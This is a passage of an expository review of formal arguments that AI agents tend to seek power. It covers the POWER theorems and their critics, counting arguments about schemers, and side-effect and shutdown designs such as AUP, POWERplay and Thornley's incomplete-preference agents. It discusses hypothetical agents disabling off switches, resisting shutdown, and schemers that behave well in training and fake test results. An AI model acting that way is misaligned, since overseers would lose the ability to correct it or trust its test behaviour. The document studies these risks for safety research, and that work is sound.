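An agent with absolute power can bring about any outcome with certainty. It can choose any point in the triangle, so its region contains every other region. No expected-utility maximiser, whether easy or hard to please, would prefer a different region. Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, because small changes in the available lotteries change expected utility only slightly. An agent with a good chance of gaining such power will therefore rarely face the difficulty with removal and boosting.

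Suppose an agent has near-absolute power, meaning it can give any outcome it chooses a probability of 98 per cent, leaving 1 per cent for each of the others. Every agent that isn't indifferent between the outcomes prefers this to boosting. On the same scale as before, it is also better than removal unless x is more than about 0.98. With uniform and independent utilities, 98 per cent of agents therefore choose near-absolute power over removal. An agent with utilities of 0, 1 and 1 still prefers removal, but near-absolute power would give it only 0.01 less expected utility.

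This makes the incompleteness less important but doesn't eliminate it. If we were almost sure that agents were extremely easy to please, we should still expect most of them to choose removal. The argument also doesn't show that an agent will run large risks to gain power. Suppose a failed attempt at near-absolute power leads to the worst outcome, and the agent can choose removal instead of making the attempt. An agent with x = 0 would accept up to a 49 per cent chance of failure, and one with x = 0.5 would accept up to 24 per cent. The agent with two equally good outcomes would accept no risk.

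Tarsney therefore expects near-absolute power to tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the downsides of seeking it are severe. How much this tells us about future systems depends on what they could realistically achieve. If some had a good chance of controlling almost everything, the argument would apply to them with few exceptions. If they existed among many other powerful agents, as people do now, seeking power would often be risky and would close off other things they might want, such as a quiet private life, so we could predict little from the theorems. He also gives no argument that the goals of real systems will resemble a random draw.

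### Power that others can share

One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but each would go along with any topping someone else suggested. Each friend can therefore guarantee any possible order, so by Tarsney's definition they all have absolute power over the pizza at once.

Tarsney thinks power must be at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't give way. If one friend insists on olives and another refuses to eat them, they can't both have the power to decide what to order. An agent that seeks power in such a situation is also, to some extent, seeking to disempower others. Tarsney leaves the question of when disempowering others is itself a convergent goal to future work.

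One reason to doubt that it usually would be comes from Gallow, who points out that an agent might face fewer choices without people around. Thorstad used this point against Turner and colleagues. But the bias Gallow found is towards having more choices for oneself, and an agent could keep people around while leaving them very few choices.

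## Whether counting goals predicts what an agent will do

Turner and colleagues count the rearrangements of a reward function that favour an action, while Gallow and Tarsney draw an agent's values at random. Neither method forecasts what a particular agent will do unless we also say how likely that agent is to have each goal. The probability that it does X is

P(X) = the sum of P(g) over all the goals g that favour X,

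where P(g) is the probability that the agent has goal g. In the earlier example with four end states, 18 of the 24 orderings of rewards favour the hub. If all 24 are equally likely, the agent goes to the hub with a probability of 75 per cent. If they are not, the probability could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, and the count stays at 18 either way.

### What the count would support if it worked

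Even if counting goals did predict behaviour, it would predict that agents avoid shutdown, and Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a different premise. He calls this problem "premise shifting". He thinks the theorems most naturally support a claim he names Shutdown Avoidance: an agent whose goals would permanently disempower humanity if achieved will probably resist being shut down. This is a useful answer to someone who thinks people could just switch a dangerous system off, but it assumes that the system has such goals, which the catastrophic pursuit claim was supposed to establish.

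Thorstad's version of the premise is narrower than it needs to be. The theorems apply to any goal, including fetching coffee, and a coffee robot that disables its off switch has taken some control away from its operators. The theorems could therefore support a modest form of the pursuit claim, but they give no reason to think the robot would go on to take control of anything else.

### Dreamland

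Thorstad's next objection, "threat durability", is that a danger matters less if engineers can easily remove it. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with a network of states called Dreamland. An agent in Dreamland can move between any two states in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, so by the theorem about optimal actions, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favour entering Dreamland as favour staying out.

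Suppose the hub still leads to A, B and C, but Dreamland has ten states in which the agent can stay permanently. A very farsighted agent goes to its favourite of the thirteen permanent states. If each is equally likely to be the favourite, the agent enters Dreamland with a probability of 10/13, or about 77 per cent. The probability was 1/4 with a single shutdown state, and it would be 99 per cent with 297 dream states.

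Thorstad thinks a defender of the theorems has two possible replies. One is to accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, in which case developers could make agents safe by teaching them about it. The other is to argue that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with this reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting. If ten similar states should count as roughly one, then we cannot learn much from a modeller's choice to draw shutdown as one state.

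The theorem still holds with Dreamland included. Suppose an agent values every dream state at 5, and A, B and C at 2, 4 and 6. There are 1,716 ways to arrange these values among the thirteen states, which together make up the orbit, and 1,320 of them put the value 6 in Dreamland. But only 6 of the 1,716 give all the dream states the same value, and each of those puts the value 6 outside Dreamland. The other 1,710 value some ways of counting sheep more than others.

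### What counts as a state?

Turner had already accepted that a count could favour shutdown in this way. In a discussion on the Alignment Forum, he considered a version of Pac-Man in which the reward function could tell apart five googolplex variants of the "game over" screen (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). He said that optimal players would then tend to die immediately, because dying would give them so many choices. But he thought this misdescribed the agents people build. In his view, a modeller cannot choose the MDP freely, because the agent's design fixes which situations it can distinguish and which actions it can take, and the world fixes what each action leads to.

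One commenter replied that this only moves the choice of encoding to the agent's design. A designer could give Pac-Man three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and surviving forever. Survival would then offer no more permanent states than death. Turner agreed that a problem may have more than one reasonable encoding, but said that each agent's encoding is a matter of fact. A forecaster who doesn't know the encoding can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

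This is a good answer to the objection that the count is arbitrary, but it makes the theorems harder to use. Applying them seemed to require knowing only the layout of the environment, but on Turner's account it also requires knowing how the agent represents that environment. Even that may not be enough, because a robot's camera may record two positions of a dust particle as different images, although no goal anyone would give the robot depends on the difference.

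Another commenter showed that adding irrelevant detail to the states can make it false that most goals favour survival. Suppose each state includes a log of every action the agent has chosen. Different sequences of actions then always lead to different states, so the possible futures form a tree. If the agent always has the same number of actions and the rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER.

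For example, suppose an agent presses one of two buttons at each of ten steps, and pressing the left button at the first step shuts it down. If the log keeps recording presses after shutdown, when they have no effect, there are 1,024 possible logs, and half begin with shutdown. An agent whose favourite log is chosen at random from these therefore shuts itself down half the time.

The commenter found it absurd that a log that affects nothing could abolish instrumental convergence. Turner replied that the log does abolish convergence for most goals defined over the logged states, since such a goal can reward any sequence of button presses. He expected convergence to hold in practice, because the goals people want to give an agent have more structure than that. His reply is sensible, but it depends on which goals people are likely to choose, and the theorems were supposed to work without that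 information. Gallow and Tarsney reached different results about the agent's survival for a similar reason, since Gallow counted the same outcome with the agent alive and with the agent dead as separate worlds.

### Counterexamples from the structure of the environment

The same commenter also questioned how many environments the theorems cover. One counterexample was a car on a one-way street with five stopping places. At each of the first four, the car can stay or drive on, but at the last it must stay for ever, as if it had been shut down. Staying always preserves more POWER, because the car can still reach every place ahead. But if the car is farsighted and each place is equally likely to be its favourite, the probability that leaving is best is 4/5 at the first place, 3/4 at the second and 2/3 at the third.

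Turner answered that the theorem about farsighted agents does not apply to the choice between staying and driving on, because a car that stays can still reach the same places later. The theorem does apply to where the car ends up, which is the last place only a fifth of the time. So it correctly predicts that most such agents avoid ending in shutdown, but someone who used it to predict each move would usually be wrong.

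The commenter also disputed the claim by Turner and colleagues that a robot would tend not to break a vase, arguing that every goal that favours an intact vase has a mirror image that favours a broken one, and that most other goals are indifferent. Turner replied that he meant only that most agents would not break the vase immediately. Both can be right if, for example, half the possible final states have a broken vase and half an intact one. A perfectly farsighted robot that wants the vase broken loses nothing by waiting, so leaving it alone for now is optimal under every goal, yet half of the robots will eventually break it.

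A third case is Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random. Because the ghost's position remains uncertain, a player who survives cannot reach any particular final state with certainty. The condition about copies therefore fails, as it did when survival offered Pac-Man only lotteries, so the theorem does not establish whether most players would choose survival or death.

The commenter complained that the paper gave no reasonably simple description of the environments it covers and no argument that they are the important ones. Turner agreed that the paper needed a clearer explanation, but he thought the environments were interesting enough because the theory usually worked when he tried it on a new example. His results are some evidence for this, although he chose the examples himself.

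### An agent does not maximise rearrangements of its values

Thorstad's remaining objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the list of states. He imagines an agent that can shut down, enter a room on the left or enter a room on the right. It values shutdown at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0, so it will shut itself down. Swapping the 3 with one of the 2s would send it left, and swapping the 3 with one of the 1s would send it right. But the agent maximises the values it has, so we can't learn directly from these swaps what it will do. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness of involution", where an involution is a rearrangement that swaps pairs of states.

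Thorstad suggests the count is meant to show that the agent was lucky. On this interpretation, slightly different training could easily have given it one of the rearranged sets of values, so if people train many such agents, many will avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies with an example about himself. He could help an old lady cross the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. With the values swapped, he would rob her. But he could not easily have had those values, because his upbringing and capacity for moral learning were not equally likely to produce both sets.

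Thorstad then adds blackmail and murder, which he values at −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange the four values, 18 make some crime the best option. This raises the share of arrangements that favour crime from one in two to three in four, but he is no more likely to commit a crime.

The example shows that counting goals can be useless when we know something about how an agent acquired its values, but it doesn't show that machines acquire good values. We trust Thorstad around old ladies because we have a lot of experience of people with ordinary upbringings. He goes on to say that a superintelligent agent with imperfect moral learning and imperfect training data would still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. Even an agent that reached this conclusion might not be motivated to act on it. Thorstad himself separated moral understanding from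 moral motivation in 2024, though he put the burden of argument on anyone who claims that a superintelligent agent would lack either.

A commenter on LessWrong gave an example that doesn't involve morality. An agent can stop or continue at each of up to a million steps, and each possible reward function rewards stopping at one particular step only. Continuing at the first step is therefore optimal under 999,999 of the million reward functions, while stopping at step 436 is optimal under only one. A trainer can still get an agent that stops at step 436, because the trainer chooses the reward function and does not draw it at random.

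Training might still fail, because an untrained agent that tossed a coin at every step would almost never reach step 436. The trainer might have to show it examples. But training would be just as hard if the limit were 500 steps instead of a million, because the difficulty depends on how the agent explores, not on how many other goals it might have had. The commenter thought random selection was a more reasonable model of what training leaves undetermined. Krakovna and Kramar used it that way, applying it to goals that fit the training equally well.

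### The dispute over counting arguments

A wider dispute arose in 2024 over whether such a model is reasonable. Carlsmith had earlier written a report on whether training might produce a schemer, an AI system that behaves well only to gain power later. One argument he set out is that a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to earn high reward, while a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since good behaviour during training would serve them all. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers, so other things equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. This argument relies on instrumental convergence, because it assumes that nearly all those goals would give the system a reason to behave well during training.

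Belrose and Pope (2024) replied in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never learn anything general. Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so 19,999 to the power of 99,999,008 functions fit the examples perfectly. Nearly all of these functions get most of the other problems wrong, yet trained networks get many right. Networks that generalise badly are possible too. Belrose and Pope report that Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately trained some that did almost perfectly on their training examples and no better than chance on new ones.

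Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. It works for dice because people make dice so that each face is equally likely. If we applied it to every orientation in which a die could come to rest, we would expect dice to keep landing on their corners. They also consider a weaker version, which applies indifference only to whatever is most fundamental in explaining the rest. This would justify counting goals if an AI system had a separate component that held its goal and drove its behaviour. But they think a goal is usually just a convenient description of behaviour the system has learned, so there is no special reason to count goals. Belrose later explained that this second argument is needed only if the first doesn't rule out every form of indifference.

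Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope had counted the wrong things. Training adjusts a network's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and many different settings can produce the same function. Simple functions tend to have more such settings. Suppose programs are 20 bits long, and a simple rule takes 5 bits to specify while a complicated one takes 15. The remaining bits can be anything, so 32,768 programs implement the simple rule and only 32 implement the complicated one. Even if there were a hundred complicated rules, a program chosen at random from all of these would follow the simple rule about 91 per cent of the time. Counting parameter settings in this way predicts that networks will generalise.

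Another participant said that a calculation no longer relies on indifference if it uses the distribution from which developers actually draw a network's initial parameters, and so should not be called a counting argument. The concession that the probabilities must come from facts about networks is more important than the name. Hubinger's correction keeps the form of the argument, but the conclusion now depends on whether schemers are common among the networks that training reaches, which nobody in the dispute could measure.

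In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Byrnes argued that evidence of networks generalising well to new problems cannot rule out scheming. A network that had merely memorised its training examples would fail on new problems of the same kind, but a capable schemer would pass, because giving the right answers serves its goal. He added that the counting argument carries almost no weight for systems incapable of such deception, such as the agents trained on CoinRun.

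CoinRun provides some evidence on the other side. The agent had learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin, but it learned to go for the coin when experimenters moved the coin in a couple of per cent of training episodes. Astronomically many strange rules would also have fitted those episodes. This suggests that a little well-chosen training can settle what an agent will do even when counting goals does not, at least for a system too simple to deceive its trainers.

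Belrose and Pope concluded that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 per cent or less. Their criticism of the counting argument does not support so low a number. They would also need positive evidence that training avoids schemers, and they offer only brief arguments for that. One is that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes gradually, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour abruptly when it sees an opportunity.

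### A default that evidence can revise

The best defence of counting is Carlsmith's more modest "hazy" counting argument. It says that there seem to be lots of ways for training to produce a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless someone can explain why training would avoid it. Carlsmith compared this to guessing which restaurant Bob went to. If many of the restaurants are Chinese, we should give a fair probability to a Chinese one, even if a similar guess about Bob's leisure turned out wrong. People who try to be agnostic will often give high probabilities to things that turn out false. Carlsmith asked his critics what they would do instead.

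*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox, a nineteenth-century puzzle, to explain why even a default is hard to find. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line between two points on the circle) is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two ends at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random from the whole disc. Each method treats some set of possibilities as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which method to use. Dreamland has the same problem, with answers of 1/4 and 10/13.

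In the discussion of that post, a defender of counting argued that under almost any reasonable description, goals compatible with human survival make up a tiny share. The post's author replied with an analogy: very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but natural selection produces legs again and again. The author still accepted that counts provide some evidence, though less the further they are from how developers actually train systems. Belrose and Pope had denied that counts provide any, although Belrose thought it fair to call a negligible amount "no evidence". The defender said that almost all the work lies in figuring out how the details of training change the starting estimate.

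A few test results can make the choice of how to describe the states almost irrelevant. With one shutdown state and three others, the count gives odds of 3 to 1 against a goal that favours accepting shutdown. Suppose the system accepts shutdown in an unfamiliar test, and that this is nine times as likely if its goal favours accepting. The odds become 9 to 3 in favour, a probability of 75 per cent. If we had described shutdown as ten states, the odds would have started at 10 to 3 in favour, and the same result would have raised the probability to 97 per cent. After a second independent result of the same kind, the two probabilities are 96 and 99.6 per cent, so the choice of description makes little difference. But if a system that secretly wanted to avoid shutdown would pass the test just as often, the result should not change the odds, however many times we repeat it.

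The most useful evidence would be hard for a deceptive system to fake, or would come from the training process itself. Researchers could train many copies of a system with small differences in data and random starting parameters, then compare how they behave in situations far from their training. If the copies' goals varied widely, Thorstad would be wrong to deny that different values could easily have come about, and counting goals would be a better guide to behaviour. Counting would be almost irrelevant if nearly all the copies ended up with similar goals. It would also help to know whether a system distinguishes between the states that the modeller counts separately, and whether a little extra training reliably corrects a wrong goal, as it did in CoinRun.

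In a section headed "Nothing from nothing", Thorstad similarly argues, following Gallow, that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a worrying sense without substantive assumptions about what those agents are like. He had made a related point in 2024, that if a theorem assumes nothing about the people who build a system, the most we can learn from it is that they should use some judgement. Anyone who predicts that a system will accept shutdown also needs assumptions about its training, including Thorstad when he relies on the system's capacity for moral learning.

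The formal version made part of this weakness much easier to find. Bostrom wrote of "a wide range of final goals" without saying how to count them, so nobody could have changed the count by redrawing one state. Once Turner and colleagues had defined "most", critics could add dream states or a log of actions and calculate the effect. The mathematics helped less with the question of why an agent is likely to have a goal because it is one of many. Anyone could have asked Bostrom that, and Turner and colleagues answer it only by assuming that each goal in an orbit counts equally. A reader who knew only their paper's title, *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, could easily take "tend" as a prediction about the agents people will build.

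## Using the formal measures to design and compare agents

A measure of power can be useful even if counting goals does not predict what agents will do. Researchers can calculate it for a particular agent, penalise an agent for changing it, or build an agent that tries to increase people's power. The use tested most in experiments is a penalty that Turner devised before he had proved any theorems about power.

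### Penalising changes in what an agent could do

Designers can easily reward a robot for crossing a room, but they can't list everything it should avoid breaking on the way. Turner's *Towards a New Impact Measure* (2018) proposed a general penalty for large effects. Turner thought this was a major step towards neutralising three of Omohundro's drives: self-improvement, self-protection and resource acquisition.

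He called the method attainable utility preservation (AUP). The attainable utility of a goal is the highest total reward the agent could get by pursuing that goal from now on. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and the agent loses reward whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them. The hope is that an agent that stays able to achieve many random goals also stays able to achieve the one its designers should have given it. The designers could then correct their mistake before the agent does irreversible damage.

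Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give this formula for the reward of taking action a in state s:

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

R is the reward for the task, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the attainable utility of auxiliary goal i after the agent takes action a in state s. The designer chooses λ, and a higher value makes the agent more cautious.

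Suppose a crate blocks a robot's way, and the robot has three auxiliary goals, each with an attainable utility of 100 if it does nothing. Pushing the crate would wedge it permanently in a corner and change the three utilities to 100, 80 and 60. The penalty is 60 and the scale is 300, so with λ at 0.67 the push reduces the robot's reward by 0.67 × 60/300, or about 0.13. Walking round the crate takes two extra steps, each of which changes every utility by 1 and so reduces the reward by less than 0.01. If the task has a reward of 1 and the discount rate is 0.996, the delay reduces the total by about 0.01 more. The robot therefore walks round the crate, even though it has no instructions about crates.

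AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, to discourage the agent from disabling its off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step that the agent is on, and that people will shut the agent down after two steps unless it disables the switch. At a discount rate of 0.996, staying on for ever has a value of 250. Disabling the switch preserves this value, so a penalty for losses alone would not discourage it. AUP counts the difference between 250 and nothing as a very large change. It will detect this change even with a random set of auxiliary goals, if the realisation claim holds for staying on.

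The formula misses the effect of disabling the switch if the agent looks only one step ahead. An agent that does nothing now could still disable the switch at the next step, so doing nothing and disabling it now seem almost equally good for the auxiliary goal. Turner and colleagues put the penalty at 1, but by their own rules it should be 0, since an agent that waits one step and then disables the switch is never off. They fix this by having the agent simulate several steps of inaction after each choice and compare where it ends up.

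### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small grids, each built around one possible side effect:

- Options: the agent can push a crate irreversibly into a corner.
- Damage: the agent can bump into a person who is pacing across its path.
- Correction: the agent can disable an off switch.
- Offset: the agent earns its reward by saving a vase from falling off a conveyor belt, and can then put the vase back.
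- Interference: the agent can stop a pallet that is moving towards a person.

Each trial used 30 randomly drawn auxiliary reward functions. The main agents had a perfect model of the grid and planned nine steps ahead. The "model-free" agent learned by trial and error over 6,000 episodes and made only the one-step comparison. Relative reachability, an earlier method by Krakovna and colleagues, penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

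| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
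| AUP, compared with never having acted | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, full version | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

The failures depend on the baseline the penalty uses. An agent that compares the present with a world in which it never acted puts the rescued vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken in that world. An agent that compares the present with the starting state stops the pallet, because the pallet's movement counts as a change. An agent with the full penalty compares each action with doing nothing from the current state onwards, so it has no reason to do either.

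In Correction, the agent cannot both reach its goal and leave the switch alone, so the best result is to shut down with the task unfinished. The model-free agent left the switch alone only when λ was above 1, and at that setting it never finished any task that ended the episode.

Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests if it used AUP's comparison and penalised gains as well as losses. The experiment is therefore better evidence for those two choices than for measuring power through random goals. Random goals did work, however, and five were enough in the Options test. This suggests that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals rise and fall together.

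### SafeLife

Calculating attainable utilities for every state is feasible in a grid with dozens of states. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, moved to SafeLife, a game with billions of states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward for creating grey cells in marked places or removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells that don't affect its reward, and the agent can destroy them just by walking too close.

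The experiment used a single auxiliary goal. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. A second network was trained for a million steps to predict how much of this reward the agent could obtain after each action. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while the penalty's weight λ rose gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

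The researchers measured side effects by comparing the green cells at the end with where they would have been without the agent. They compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without a penalty, and with a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state:

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Simple penalty, compared with AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
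| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher | Also few side effects, less reward |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower | Fewer side effects, less reward |
| Create grey cells while others appear at random | 39% | 111% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects in all four tasks, but the amount varied a great deal. The simple penalty did well wherever the grid was otherwise still, because almost any change was then the agent's doing. AUP's clearest advantage came in the fourth task, where the world kept changing by itself. It also let the agent move a crate and put it back later at little cost. Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, any goal's attainable utilities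 in the two states differ by at most

(1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ).

At their discount rate of 0.97, this is 1 for a single step and about 8.8 for ten steps, whereas a permanent loss can be as large as 33. The theorems about POWER include a bound of the same form.

Adding auxiliary goals reduced side effects in the small grids, but in SafeLife four or eight goals worked worse than one, and Turner and colleagues don't know why. They suspected that the penalty also helped the agent learn its task, which would explain the higher reward in two of the tasks. They mostly tested agents on the levels used in training, but in a separate experiment with a new level in every episode, the agent with the penalty also caused fewer side effects than PPO.

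### What the penalty and the theorems owe each other

Turner had no formal explanation for AUP's success in 2019. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, he said he wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to find out what about the structure of the world makes preserving random goals preserve the intended one. AUP came from Omohundro's informal argument and some intuitions about side effects. The theorems came later, from trying to understand AUP, so AUP is not one of their benefits.

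The theorems partly resolve Turner's question by helping to explain why shutdown and other irreversible steps affect so many goals at once. But they are about how many goals make each option preferable, which does not establish that a few random goals can stand in for the particular one that people want. In a chapter of his dissertation, Turner modelled that problem as a game in which the agent learns its true goal only after it has been acting for some time. Until then, its best policy is to maximise its average performance over all the goals it might receive. This is close to maximising POWER over a distribution of plausible goals.

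The theorems made Turner less hopeful about AUP. He told AXRP that very few objectives would lead a powerful maximiser to choose a harmless outcome, and that maximising an objective now seemed the wrong way to think about a safe system. He also expected competition to defeat the method, because if λ controlled how much impact a system could have, each company would be tempted to allow slightly more impact than its rivals did.

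Drawing on a paper by Krakovna and colleagues, the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, raised a problem with the comparison to doing nothing. Suppose an agent opens a door to leave a house, and the wind will now blow in and break a vase. If the agent does nothing further, the vase breaks, so closing the door counts as a change and is penalised. Turner had no general solution that didn't also lead agents to undo the effects of their own work. Some environments also have no safe equivalent of doing nothing. For example, a driver at speed can't safely let go of the wheel.

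Random goals are also a poor guide when the world is described in detail. Most goals defined over a full description of a room would concern the positions of air molecules, so an agent that preserved its ability to achieve them might pay little attention to the vase. This is the earlier problem of what counts as a state, and a designer can again reduce it by choosing goals at the level of detail that people care about.

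In his dissertation, Turner said he was not offering a reliable way to prevent AI agents from seeking power. In October 2024 he wrote that the work on AUP had not yet mattered for advanced AI. The worry that a cleaning robot would smash vases in its hurry seemed quaint to him, since a robot built on a language model would understand what people meant. He thought AUP might still help such a system check with people before drastic actions, although asking it to check might be enough.

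*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adapts the penalty to language-model agents by replacing attainable utilities with scores from a group of overseers. Overman and Bayati point out that the original version required the designer to calculate those utilities, gave no principled way to choose λ, and guaranteed nothing about how often the agent would do harm. Their version keeps the form of the penalty, but it no longer measures power because the scores can be arbitrary.

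### Computing POWER for one agent and for two

Edouard Harris, of Gladstone AI, and Simon Suo calculated POWER directly in a series of experiments in 2022. Their software, POWERplay, estimates the POWER of each square in a small grid from a large sample of random reward functions.

We can predict a very shortsighted agent's POWER from the earlier formula for the highest of n random rewards. An agent in a dead end can stay or go back, so its POWER is 2/3. At a crossroads it can stay or go in any of four directions, so its POWER is 5/6. As the agent becomes more farsighted, its POWER depends less on nearby junctions and more on its position in the whole maze. The differences in POWER between positions also shrink, because the agent can always walk back.

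*Misalignment-by-default in multi-agent systems* adds a second agent. One agent represents a human and the other an AI system that learns much faster, so the AI agent finds its best policy against fixed human behaviour. Harris and Suo varied how closely the two agents' rewards matched. When the rewards were unrelated, positions that gave the AI agent more POWER tended to give the human agent less.

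A smaller example shows how unrelated goals can lead to conflict. Suppose a shared room will end up in one of three states, and whoever holds the controls chooses which. Each agent's rewards for the three states are random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent at the controls can expect 3/4, the average of the highest of three. What the other agent gets depends on how its goal is related to the first:

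| Relation between the goals | Agent at the controls | Other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Unrelated | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Opposed | 3/4 | 1/4 |

If the controls pass from the human to a machine with unrelated goals, the human's expected reward falls from 3/4 to 1/2. The human loses reward because only one of them can choose, even though the machine's goals aren't opposed to the human's. If each agent had a separate room, neither would lose anything.

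Turner and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that agents gain power at other agents' expense. These experiments support the conjecture only for grids in which the agents' actions affect each other's rewards. POWERplay measures how much power each position offers to an agent that plays perfectly. It does not test whether trained agents seek power, although *The Veto Variable* cites it as evidence that power-seeking is measurable in small environments. The calculation also grows quickly, since a grid of nine squares has nine positions for one agent and 81 joint positions for two, and nobody can list the states of the world in which a large language model operates.

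### Keeping an agent willing to shut down

Evan Ryan Gunter, Yevgeny Liokumovich and Victoria Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in testing will still accept it in a slightly different environment. They adopt the MDP framework and treat resisting shutdown as the most important form of power-seeking, but they don't use the formula for POWER.

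Gunter and her co-authors find that small changes to an agent's environment can be harmless or disastrous. Suppose shutting down and carrying on are both worth 1 to an optimal agent, and it happens to shut down. If carrying on becomes worth a millionth more, the agent never shuts down. If shutting down had been worth 1.1, a change that small would have made no difference. They prove that for near-optimal policies, under suitable conditions, a small enough change to the environment will not make the agent take longer to shut down. They also prove a limit on how fast the probability of not shutting down can grow for a second class of policies, which is meant to include language models. To use either result, a developer would need to know how far deployment differs from testing by the paper's measure of distance, which is hard to establish for a system that talks to the public.

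In *The Shutdown Problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2024) proves three theorems about agents with a shutdown button. They suggest that agents which meet some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to get the button pressed or keep it from being pressed, even when they must give something up to do so. He uses preference orderings from decision theory, not POWER.

Suppose an agent can compare any two outcomes, and considers shutting down early with five paperclips exactly as good as running to the end with eight. If it expects to make nine by running to the end, it must prefer that to shutting down, so it has a reason to prevent its shutdown button from being pressed. If it expects to make seven, it has a reason to get the button pressed. It could be indifferent to shutdown in all three cases only if it didn't care whether it made seven, eight or nine paperclips, and then it would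 be of little use.

Thornley proposes dropping the assumption that the agent has complete preferences, meaning that it can compare any two outcomes. His agent prefers nine paperclips to eight if it runs for the same length of time in both outcomes. It has no preference between outcomes in which it runs for different lengths of time, even if one of them is made slightly better. This agent can work hard without caring when it shuts down. *The Veto Variable* argues that nearly any goal gives an agent a reason to reduce people's power to override it, but concedes that its argument assumes complete preferences and so does not cover an agent like Thornley's.

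Thornley and several colleagues then trained simple agents in gridworlds to behave this way in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (2024). They rewarded an agent for collecting coins, but reduced the reward for an episode of a given length the more often the agent had already chosen that length. The agents learned to collect coins efficiently at each length and to choose between lengths at random. This directly demonstrates that training can produce the intended pattern, though only in tiny environments.

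A more capable agent might not keep its gaps in preference, because they could leave it worse off, like Omohundro's traveller. It could swap nine paperclips for an early shutdown with five, then swap that for eight paperclips, one fewer than it started with. It can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one it has already turned down, but developers would have to make sure it learned this rule too.

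### Agents that increase people's power

AUP measures what the robot could do, but people who worry about a broken vase are usually thinking of what they have lost. When Filan raised this with Turner on AXRP, Turner agreed that AUP measures the robot's abilities instead of people's in large part because they are easier to calculate. A designer knows which actions a robot can take, but it is hard to list everything a person might do.

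In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham take the idea of averaging over many possible goals from the theory of POWER and apply it to people. Their metric measures how well each person could achieve a wide variety of possible goals, allowing for human mistakes and social norms. The AI agent then tries to increase the total across people, choosing better actions more often but not always choosing the best one.

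The total also gives extra weight to people with little power. For example, if we add the square roots of two people's power, power levels of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.26, while 0.5 and 0.5 give about 1.41. An agent using this total would prefer the equal division, although the plain sum is 1 in both cases.

Heitzig and Potham derive algorithms for calculating the measure from a model of the world, and work through its consequences in various simple situations. They suggest that such an objective might be beneficial, and safer than maximising a utility function directly. A designer would still have to supply that model and decide which human goals to include, so the result depends on the same choices that critics of the counting theorems questioned.

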